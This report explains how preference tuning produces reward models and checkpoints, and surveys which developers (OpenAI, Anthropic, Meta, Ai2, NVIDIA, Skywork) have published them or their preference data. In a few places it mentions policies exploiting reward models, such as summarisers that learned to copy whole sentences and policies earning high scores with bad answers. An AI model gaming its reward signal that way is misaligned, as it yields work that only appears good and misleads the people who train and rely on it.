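# Why AI developers rarely publish reward models and intermediate training checkpoints

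## How preference tuning works and what it produces

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Developers of AI assistants use it, together with other kinds of training, to turn a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. This work also produces reward models, which score answers and so supply a target for later training, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one point in training. Developers often let the public download the final model or sell access to it, but they publish reward models and intermediate checkpoints much less often. Outsiders who want to know why an assistant behaves as it does must therefore usually work from the final model.

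*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT. Later pipelines have more stages and other ways of scoring answers, but this one already produces most of the kinds of files this report covers.

### From text predictor to first assistant

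Pretraining comes first and produces the base model. The network adjusts its weights to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, states that the larger of its two models was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens.

A base model does little more than continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how a base model and an assistant built on it respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The assistant, Tülu 3 405B, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

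Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces the first part of that change. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues training the base model to predict the next token, using only these examples. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors and from customers trying earlier models. The result is a new set of weights, the SFT model.

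The SFT model saved at the end of its stage is a stage checkpoint. Training software also saves copies during a run, and companies routinely use these within-run checkpoints. DeepSeek's engineers rolled pretraining back to an earlier state when the error suddenly spiked. OpenAI's team had to decide how long to train its SFT models. The models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the usual prediction error, but further passes raised the ratings that people gave. The team therefore chose its final SFT model by the scores of a reward model, so the reward model influenced the assistant even before reinforcement learning began.

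### Preference data

Preference data consists of comparisons because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing an excellent one. The developer gives the SFT model the same prompt several times, then asks a person or an AI to compare the answers. Each record holds the prompt, the answers and the verdict.

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded at least 198,000 comparisons. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also rated each answer overall from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement.

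The meaning of "better" in such data depends on the annotator instructions, the written guidance that tells labelers how to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness against each other. OpenAI's labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, even when a request might cause harm. For the final evaluation, OpenAI asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead. Someone who had the comparisons but not the instructions could easily mistake the first policy for the labelers' own preferences.

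Three features of the data limit what anyone can learn from it. First, as Lambert points out, the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Second, developers discard detail. Anthropic's early interface let labelers rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training reduced each rating to a win or loss. Third, the data is specific to a particular model. Developers want comparisons between answers from the current checkpoint or a closely related one, because models write differently and judgments of one model's habits may be of little use in training another.

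Developers can create some preference data without human judges. A program can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, the developer can generate one answer with that requirement in the prompt and one without it, then label the first as preferred.

### The reward model

Developers use these individual judgments to train a reward model, a function that can score any answer. They usually start with the SFT model and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. Training on the preference data then produces a second set of weights, separate from the assistant's.

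Labelers supply choices rather than numbers, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that the labeler chooses A is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, and the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeler's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. If the choice was B, the next update moves the two scores closer together or reverses them.

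The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, and adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt would leave every prediction unchanged. A score therefore means little by itself, as does the gap between the scores of answers to two different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

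InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, although the largest InstructGPT had 175 billion. Training a reward model of the larger size proved unstable. In a separate test, OpenAI divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and held out the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. This accuracy is respectable, since two labelers agree with each other at roughly the same rate, but the models still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

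### Reinforcement learning against the score

The next stage trains the assistant to earn high scores. The model in training is now the policy, and it begins as a copy of the SFT model. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels on them. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in OpenAI's case proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

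$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The first term is the expected reward, and it pulls the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an answer and the probability the starting model gave it. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely to give a certain answer. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 from its score.

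The reward model is accurate only for answers somewhat like those in its training data, so the penalty keeps the policy close to such answers. It also preserves variety, since an unrestrained policy could settle on one high-scoring answer for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a known exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the earlier example, where A scores 2 and B scores 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the reward model ranked A above B by mistake, the odds of the worse answer grow by the same factor. Nobody can tell from the reward model alone how far the developer pushed the policy towards high-scoring answers, because that also depends on β.

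For the final version of InstructGPT, OpenAI also trained the policy on some ordinary pretraining text because its scores on some standard language tests had fallen. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

Developers can repeat this process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, training a new reward model on them, and using that model to train a new policy. A single assistant may thus have had several reward models, each suited to a different checkpoint.

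A reward model can also improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A larger n optimizes the answer more strongly for the reward model's score, much as a smaller β does in training.

### Direct preference optimisation

A developer can tune on preferences and never train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, runs the exact solution above in reverse. If the ideal policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the ideal policy:

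$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it cancels because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. The remaining formula gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy and the starting model, so developers can train the policy on it directly. If the policy has doubled the starting model's probability of the winning answer and halved that of the losing one, then with β at 0.1 the implied rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, and the implied probability of the labeler's choice is about 0.53. Training continues to widen the gap between the two rewards, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order.

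DPO trains the policy directly on preference data, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. The reward is only implicit, in the ratio of the probabilities that the two checkpoints assign to a response. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, without the sampling and scoring that reinforcement learning requires. Lambert calls it the most prominent of a family of such methods.

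### Rubrics, language-model graders and correctness checks

Reinforcement learning needs a score, but the score need not come from a reward model in the InstructGPT sense. "Grader" is the broader term for anything that scores answers during training. The practical difference is that a classic reward model stores its standard of judgement in weights learned from preference data, while other graders have most or all of it written in text or code.

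Correctness checks are the simplest case. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes competitive-programming problems in which software compiles the policy's program and runs it against tests. The reward is based on no human preference and is 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

Medical advice and essays can't be tested this way, so developers increasingly score them with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubrics are becoming the default for open-ended tasks. Each criterion has a weight, a language model decides whether the answer meets it, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 3 points for urging emergency care, 2 for naming likely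 causes and 1 for plain wording. An answer that omits only the causes would score 4 out of 6, or 0.67. People can inspect the criteria in a way that they can't inspect a reward model's parameters. However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that the score depends heavily on the quality of the model that applies the criteria.

The grader model may belong to someone else. Rezaei and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the grader in their rubric-based training baseline, and the medical prompts alone required about a million grading calls. A developer who trains this way has the rubrics, the grader's instructions and the scores, but no grader weights to release. Their own method uses no grader. They show the rubric to a frozen copy of the base model, which raises its answers' scores by 30 to 45 percentage points, and train a second copy to imitate the first without seeing the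 rubric.

Large pipelines combine all of these. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an earlier NVIDIA report, reinforcement learning began with checkable tasks, moved on to software engineering and ended with a separate stage for human feedback. The 3.5 version combines checkable tasks and human feedback in one stage and sends each answer to the grader for its kind of task. After 120 steps of that stage, the engineers trained specialists from the checkpoint. A DeepSeek model graded the reasoning specialist's answers in mathematics and science. The chat specialist trained against a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in text before giving a verdict. It compared each answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 and averaged the scores across rubrics.

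The last major stage used no grader and relied on distillation, which trains one model on the outputs or scores of another. The step-120 checkpoint generated answers, and for every token the engineers compared its probability with the relevant specialist's, then adjusted it towards the specialist's. In this stage, the specialists' checkpoints supplied the training signal that a reward model supplied in 2022. The reasoning specialist was the copy saved after 80 updates and the video specialist was the copy from step 60, so a checkpoint from partway through a run can be used directly to train the released model, as well as being a record of how training went.

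DeepSeek gave up conventional reward models. For tasks with no simple way to check an answer, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using rubrics and a generative reward model that is the policy itself. The same network writes answers and grades them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both, so the grader changes during training. To reconstruct how it scored an answer at some step, a researcher would need the policy's checkpoint from that step and the rubric for the prompt.

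A developer may therefore have no single reward model to publish. Its reward signal could come from a file of weights, a folder of rubrics and test programs, or a checkpoint of the assistant from halfway through a training run. The table lists the artefacts of these pipelines and the research each makes possible.

| Artefact | What it contains | What it lets a researcher do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weights after pretraining | Find out which abilities and biases were present before assistant training; repeat the later stages with different data |
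| Stage checkpoints | Weights at the end of SFT, preference tuning and other stages | Trace a behaviour to the stage that introduced it; start an experiment from the developer's own starting point |
| Within-run checkpoints | Weights from points inside one stage | See when a behaviour appeared, and whether it came suddenly or by degrees |
| Preference data | Prompts, answers and verdicts | Look for biases in the verdicts, such as a taste for long answers; train new reward models or run DPO |
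| Annotator instructions | Guidance on how to judge answers | Separate what the developer asked for from what the annotators brought with them |
| Reward model | Weights that turn a prompt and an answer into a score | Score any answer, including ones the policy never gave; search for bad answers with high scores; run best-of-n sampling or fresh reinforcement learning |
| Rubrics and other graders | Criteria, grader prompts, test programs and, in some cases, grader weights | Read the stated standard; grade the same answers with another model; look for faults in the checks |
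| Training code and logs | Software, settings such as β, and records of reward and divergence | Rerun the training; see how hard the developer optimised against each score |

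## Which reward models have been published

Reward models are easy to find online. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called RewardBench and tested more than 80 reward models, with 400 million to 70 billion parameters. Far fewer developers have published the reward model they used to train an assistant they released.

Researchers can learn different things from a reward model depending on whether its developer used it to train a released assistant. For example, a finding that the model overrates long answers may explain why an assistant trained against it rambles. If the developer built the model as a stand-alone tool, the finding describes that tool and at most hints at what private reward models are like.

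### OpenAI's early reward models

OpenAI published reward models with both of its early papers on preference tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers chose the best of four candidate texts. The style tasks needed only 5,000 choices, while the summarisers used 60,000. During the summarisation runs, the team kept collecting labels on the language model's outputs as it changed, and retrained the reward model 19 times.

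Ziegler and colleagues released code for the simpler case in which the reward model stays fixed, and it works only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They also released fine-tuned versions of that model and some of the human labels from the larger runs. The instructions in OpenAI's code repository, *lm-human-preferences*, let users skip reward training and start reinforcement learning with the supplied models, so the release did include reward model weights. It did not include the 774-million-parameter reward models used to train the paper's summarisers, which failed by learning to copy whole sentences. OpenAI explained in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that this happened because labelers whom it had asked only to ensure accuracy preferred copied sentences.

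The second release came closer to the research. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained four successive reward models and used the last, rm4, for the main results, in versions with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The repository, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), has 64,832 human comparisons and code to run the supervised baseline, the trained reward model and the final policy. In the example commands, the policy summarises 32 posts and rm4 then scores the summaries. The paper also gives the strength of the penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy (a β of 0.05) and how far that policy moved from its starting point (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 18), which indicate how hard OpenAI optimised against the reward model's score.

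This release also covered only the smaller size. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) covers the weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, whereas the company's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, highlighted a 6.7-billion-parameter model whose news summaries people rated above the human-written references. The released files were still useful four years later, when Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline from scratch on Pythia, a family of open models, and documented more than 20 implementation details. They could check their work against OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter checkpoint, which their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed.

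### Commercial assistants

Neither of those projects was a commercial assistant. InstructGPT (2022) was OpenAI's first preference-tuned model to serve paying customers at scale, and its reward model stayed private. The InstructGPT repository contains a model card, sample outputs and links to two sets of labelling instructions. It does not include the labellers' comparisons or the weights of either the policy or the 6-billion-parameter reward model.

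The instructions are a poor substitute for the missing files. One document explains how to label toxic text. The other is the guidance for final evaluations, and it ranks helpfulness lower than OpenAI did when it collected the training data, so a reader who mistook it for the standard behind the reward model would get the priorities wrong.

OpenAI has published no reward model for ChatGPT, and Anthropic has published none for Claude. Both companies also keep the weights of those assistants private. Meta, by contrast, let anyone download the Llama 2 chat model in 2023, but did not release the reward models used to train it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) complain in *HelpSteer2*, an NVIDIA paper about a preference dataset, that Meta disclosed little about Llama 2's preference data except that it contained over a million comparisons.

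Developers can release a model's weights without releasing the reward signal used to train it. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) uses "open weights" for models that anyone can download and run, and "open source" only where the developer also supplies the training data and code. He puts Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM in the open-weights group. The open-source group contains smaller efforts, such as the OLMo and Tülu models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because the company releases much, but not all, of their data.

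### Reward models built as tools

Developers released many of the public reward models so that other people could train language models against them. NVIDIA has been the most persistent of these developers. In June 2024, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each. One was built on Meta's Llama 3 70B and the other on an in-house model with 340 billion parameters.

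Both reward models differ from the classic design, which learns only from which answer won a comparison. They learned to predict annotators' ratings of each answer, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to separate quality from length. A model trained only on comparisons may learn that longer answers are better, whereas predicting verbosity separately lets a model capture length in its own rating.

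NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) announces the release of three models under a permissive licence: a base model, an assistant called Instruct, and a reward model called Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The reward model was unusually large for a published one, nearly five times the size of the largest that Lambert and colleagues had evaluated.

In 2025 the company turned to generative reward models. In June NVIDIA (2025) published one with 49 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.3, which reasons about an answer and then outputs a whole-number score. The same work on HelpSteer3, the successor dataset, also produced a more conventional model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to its model card. In October NVIDIA (2025) added a 32-billion-parameter model that takes a principle from the user, such as a requirement that answers be brief, and scores how well an answer follows it.

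The licences on these tools vary more than their purposes. The 49-billion-parameter model falls under both NVIDIA's open model licence and Meta's Llama licence, because it is built on Meta's weights. *Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM* (2025), a page by the hosting company Featherless for a smaller NVIDIA reward model, lists a licence for internal scientific research and development. A university could study that model freely, but a company would need to check the terms before using it to train a product.

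The Chinese developer Skywork was fairly open at first but became less so within a year. In autumn 2024, it released its first series of reward models along with their training data, 80,000 preference pairs selected from public sources. This let others inspect the data, and Nathan Lambert found that some of it overlapped with RewardBench, the benchmark Skywork's model had topped. Skywork removed the overlapping examples in a second version.

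Skywork published the weights and a technical report for its second series in July 2025 but did not release the data. The flagship is an ordinary scoring model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 40 million preference pairs. Alibaba's Qwen team had worked at a similar scale on WorldPM six weeks earlier, but without comparable benchmark results. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) found signs that the Skywork flagship had overfitted to one benchmark, but he could not determine whether it had without the data. He also objected that Skywork had not tested whether the model was useful for training an assistant. Wang is the first author of *HelpSteer2* and so a competitor of sorts, but both omissions are documented.

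### Reward models that trained a published assistant

Ai2 has published reward models from several generations of its assistants, which used them in different ways. The most direct case is Tülu 2.5, a 2024 research series in which assistants were trained to score well on a reward model. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2 8B RM* describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that the institute used for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the InstructGPT paper. It was trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences from AI models rather than people, and is licensed under Apache 2.0, with Meta's Llama 3.1 licence enclosed. For a related assistant, Featherless' *llama-3-tulu-v2.5-8b-uf-mean-70b-uf-rm* (2024) records PPO training against a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The assistants trained in this series are public.

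Ai2's Tülu 3, from November 2024, includes a reward model, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM*, alongside the supervised, DPO and final checkpoints. The same 8-billion-parameter reward model is listed for the assistants with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. However, its scores were not part of the reward in the final training stage, which rewarded the policy for answers that a program could verify as correct.

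The reward model supplied the starting weights for another network, the value model, which PPO uses to predict how much reward an unfinished answer is likely to earn. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the value model predicts 0.6 halfway through a solution. If the answer turns out to be correct, it earned 0.4 more than predicted, and PPO makes the choices that followed more likely, in proportion to that difference. Starting from the reward model's weights improves the value model's early predictions because the reward model has already been trained to score answers.

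*Tulu 3* (2024) reports tests of both possible uses of the reward model. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, starting the value model from a reward model gave a better test score than starting it from the DPO checkpoint. The developers also tried adding the reward model's score to the correctness reward, at six settings of β, but training on correctness alone did better and gave less noisy results. They advise against using the reward model's scores in this stage.

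A bias in the Tülu 3 reward model could therefore have reached the final assistant only indirectly, through the value model's predictions. The earlier DPO stage is the better place to look first for the source of the assistant's style. The published reward model can still help there, because Ai2 trained it on the same preference data as the best 8-billion-parameter DPO model, and researchers can use it to see what a separate scorer learned from that data.

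The reward model also took little compute to train. It took 9 hours on eight GPUs, or 72 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took 520 GPU-hours for the smallest assistant and almost 11,800 for the largest.

Ai2 repeated the arrangement for OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is also public. It published two reward models under Apache 2.0, *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM* and *OLMo-2-1124-13B-RM*, each for an assistant of the same size. The files for the 13B model link to the exact preference dataset, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the settings for training a reward model to initialise the value network. In January 2025 Ai2 discovered that its post-trained models split text differently from their base models. It trained replacements, published them under the original names and moved the old models to names ending in "preview". Anyone pairing a reward model with an assistant from this family has to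 make sure that both are preview versions or both are replacements.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 series is the strongest evidence that a company can publish a production reward model. On 15 December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) released a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. NVIDIA stated on the model card that it had used the model in the human-feedback training of Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight assistant with 30 billion parameters. The licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use.

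The reward model was itself trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA started from a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, gave it batches of 128 prompts and had it produce eight judgements for each prompt. The data came from HelpSteer3, from a commercially usable part of a public collection of votes on the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and from a synthetic set of safety examples. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) says NVIDIA chose a generative reward model because such models cope better with unfamiliar answers than Bradley–Terry models do, which makes it harder for the policy to earn high scores with bad answers.

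NVIDIA published the reward model for the larger Nemotron 3 Super three months later. According to NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (2026), it takes a conversation and two candidate answers, scores each answer for helpfulness, and ranks the pair. It has the same base and licence as its predecessor. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that this version also follows written principles, which NVIDIA used to steer the assistant on subjects such as safety and its own identity. NVIDIA used the reward model throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and in the separate stage for human feedback.

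Even here, the published weights are only part of the reward signal. To reproduce the scores for Super, a researcher would also need the principles. The reward model's training data included some recently collected human preferences beyond the named datasets, so nobody can rebuild it exactly from those datasets alone. The developers also adjust the reward model's scores before using them to train the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a related NVIDIA model, describes the procedure adopted from Nano. The developers combine the scores from many comparisons, adjust the result for length, and give a bonus to answers that are both good and concise. Two answers with equal helpfulness scores can therefore earn different rewards, and a researcher can't rule out a preference for brevity in the training by examining the published weights alone.

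Size also limits who can use published reward models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 235 billion parameters takes up about 470 gigabytes, compared with 16 for Ai2's reward model for Tülu 3. Few university groups can run a model that large over millions of answers. NVIDIA has a still larger reward model, with 550 billion parameters and the same architecture as Nemotron 3 Ultra. The shared architecture does not establish that NVIDIA used this model to train Ultra, so it is weaker evidence than the explicit statements on the model cards for Nano and Super.

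### Access without the reward model's weights

Outsiders know some reward models only through their benchmark results. The June 2024 RewardBench leaderboard, as reproduced by Wang and colleagues, lists two proprietary models from the Canadian company Cohere, dated March and May of that year, and gives their accuracy on categories such as chat, safety and reasoning. Outsiders can use these results to compare Cohere's progress with that of its rivals, but not to find out how the models would score a new kind of answer.

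An interface does allow that. The same leaderboard included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which developers can pay to use as judges. But these are general assistants asked to compare answers. Access to GPT-4 doesn't show whether its judgments resemble the scores of the reward model that trained ChatGPT. The provider can also change or withdraw the model, making the experiment impossible to repeat.

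Calculating a DPO model's implicit reward requires both the model and the supervised checkpoint it started from. A developer who publishes both has therefore released the implicit reward too, perhaps without thinking of it as a reward model. Lambert and colleagues calculated it on RewardBench for popular chat models whose starting checkpoints were available, including Ai2's Tülu 2 with 70 billion parameters. Ai2 has published both checkpoints for every size of Tülu 3, up to 405 billion parameters. However, the implicit reward reflects what DPO did to the model and was never a fixed target during training.

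### Rubrics, graders and environments

By 2026 it had become harder to say whether a developer had released "the reward model". *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) observes that developers increasingly use generative reward models, which need substantial computing power of their own. One of its tests used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to grade a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. When a developer uses an unmodified public model as the grader, the weights are already public, and the missing piece is the text that tells the grader what to reward.

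*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes a reward system with many parts. Rule-based programs check logic, code and instruction following. A language model checks answers in science and mathematics, and in a test over 450 training steps this gave results 2% better on average than a standard program for checking mathematics. For tasks without a correct answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates the probability that the response would be preferred. StepFun built this model from its own supervised checkpoint and trained it on curated preference pairs. Another language model scores searches by whether they found the right entities. A full release would need at least two kinds of weights, the reference answers, the grading prompts and the checking programs.

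In DeepSeek's V4 pipeline, the policy itself grades its answers against rubrics. Lambert notes that DeepSeek publishes its models under the permissive MIT licence. Anyone who downloads the final policy therefore also gets the final version of the grader, but still needs the rubrics to use it as DeepSeek did.

Much of the reward signal now comes from training environments. An environment sets a task, lets the policy act over several steps and scores the outcome. For Nemotron 3 Super's software engineering stage, NVIDIA placed a code repository in an isolated container and let the model work there as an agent until it produced a code change. The reward was either full or zero, depending on the repository's tests. If the tests miss a certain kind of bug, a reader can find that flaw in the test code.

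NVIDIA has published much of what it uses for post-training. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company releases all its post-training software under Apache 2.0, including NeMo Gym, a collection of environments. On its page for Nano, NVIDIA says that it released the reinforcement learning environments and datasets as part of NeMo Gym, and it says the same for Super. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts 21 environment configurations for Super, which generated 1.2 million attempts at tasks in mathematics, code, tool use and conversation. The supervised fine-tuning release is less complete, since NVIDIA describes it as "major portions" of the data.

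The Nemotron release includes a reward model and environments, while the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 releases each include a reward model and open checking code. The table lists these releases alongside the earlier ones and the assistants whose reward models remain private.

| Developer and model | Reward artefact used in training | Reward artefact released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 experiments (2019) | 774M reward models, retrained during the summarisation runs | 124M models, training code and some human labels |
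| OpenAI, summarisation (2020) | rm4, at 1.3B and 6.7B | 1.3B rm4 and 64,832 comparisons |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 6B reward model | No weights; labelling instructions for evaluations and toxicity |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Private reward models | No reward model |
| Anthropic, Claude | Private reward models | No reward model |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Reward models trained on over a million comparisons | No reward model, although the chat model is open-weight |
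| Ai2, Tülu 2.5 (2024) | Reward models as the target for PPO | Weights, including an 8B model |
| Ai2, Tülu 3 (2024) | Correctness checks; an 8B reward model only to initialise the value model | 8B reward model, data and code |
| Ai2, OLMo 2 (2024–25) | Correctness checks; reward models to initialise the value model | 7B and 13B reward models, data and code |
| Skywork, second reward series (2025) | Stand-alone tool | Weights without the training data |
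| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 235B generative reward model and training environments | Reward model weights, environments and their datasets |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 235B generative reward model with written principles, and training environments | Reward model weights, environments and their datasets |

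## Which preference data has been published, and how contracts limit it

Anyone with the comparisons used to train a reward model can train a similar one, so published preference data could partly make up for unpublished reward models. Researchers can already download millions of comparisons, but few come from the development of a widely used assistant, partly because of how developers buy this data.

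### How developers buy human comparisons

Developers usually hire a vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages the annotators. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a seller's market in which vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names and book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

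After signing a contract, the buyer and the vendor agree on detailed written instructions covering priorities and difficult cases. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. They refine the task in the first weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early data than of the later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert estimates that a small contract of this kind costs about $500,000. He also thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that they didn't use in their final models.

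Buyers want the data in batches because the model they are tuning keeps changing. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight models of that name, says that each round of tuning changed the chat model's answers, and that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta therefore collected fresh comparisons from the latest chat model before each new round of tuning.

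After a round or two of training, comparisons can thus become outdated for the team that bought them. A researcher who wants to explain a released assistant still needs the exact comparisons the developer used at the time. Old data also keeps some value for training. Meta added public datasets, including comparisons of other companies' models, to its own data and saw no harm to its reward models.

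### Human preference data that anyone can download

Lambert's chapter states that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Lecture 8*, Lambert's slides on the same subject, says "very few" rather than none. Four datasets come close enough to full openness to test the claim.

Anthropic released the oldest of these datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply for the helpfulness data, while for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The paper also discloses that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data when Anthropic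 first reviewed its workforce.

Outsiders do not have the assistant, because Anthropic has not released the 52-billion-parameter models it trained. They also lack the comparisons in which a worker had only the weakest preference, which Anthropic dropped. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, points out that Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The dialogue data alone would therefore not be enough to reproduce the reward models.

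OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, is the best counterexample to Lambert's stricter wording. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages, nearly all written by people. The project published the messages, the combined rankings of competing replies, the contributors' guidelines, the code and the resulting models, including some it trained with reinforcement learning. It also published the messages it had filtered out as spam.

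The weakness of this data is that volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, not by the model in training. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning had a higher chat rating than a supervised model of the same size (1,068 against 979), but a lower score on a coding test (0.15 against 0.20). Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the human-written replies partly explain these mixed results. The model was built on Meta's original LLaMA, whose licence ruled out commercial use.

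NVIDIA's release came closer to current practice. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators which of two answers was better, by how much and why. They released the comparisons with the written reasons, the guidelines, a reward model and a 70-billion-parameter assistant trained with it. However, they started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preference data it has not published, so NVIDIA's comparisons can explain only the last stage of that assistant's training.

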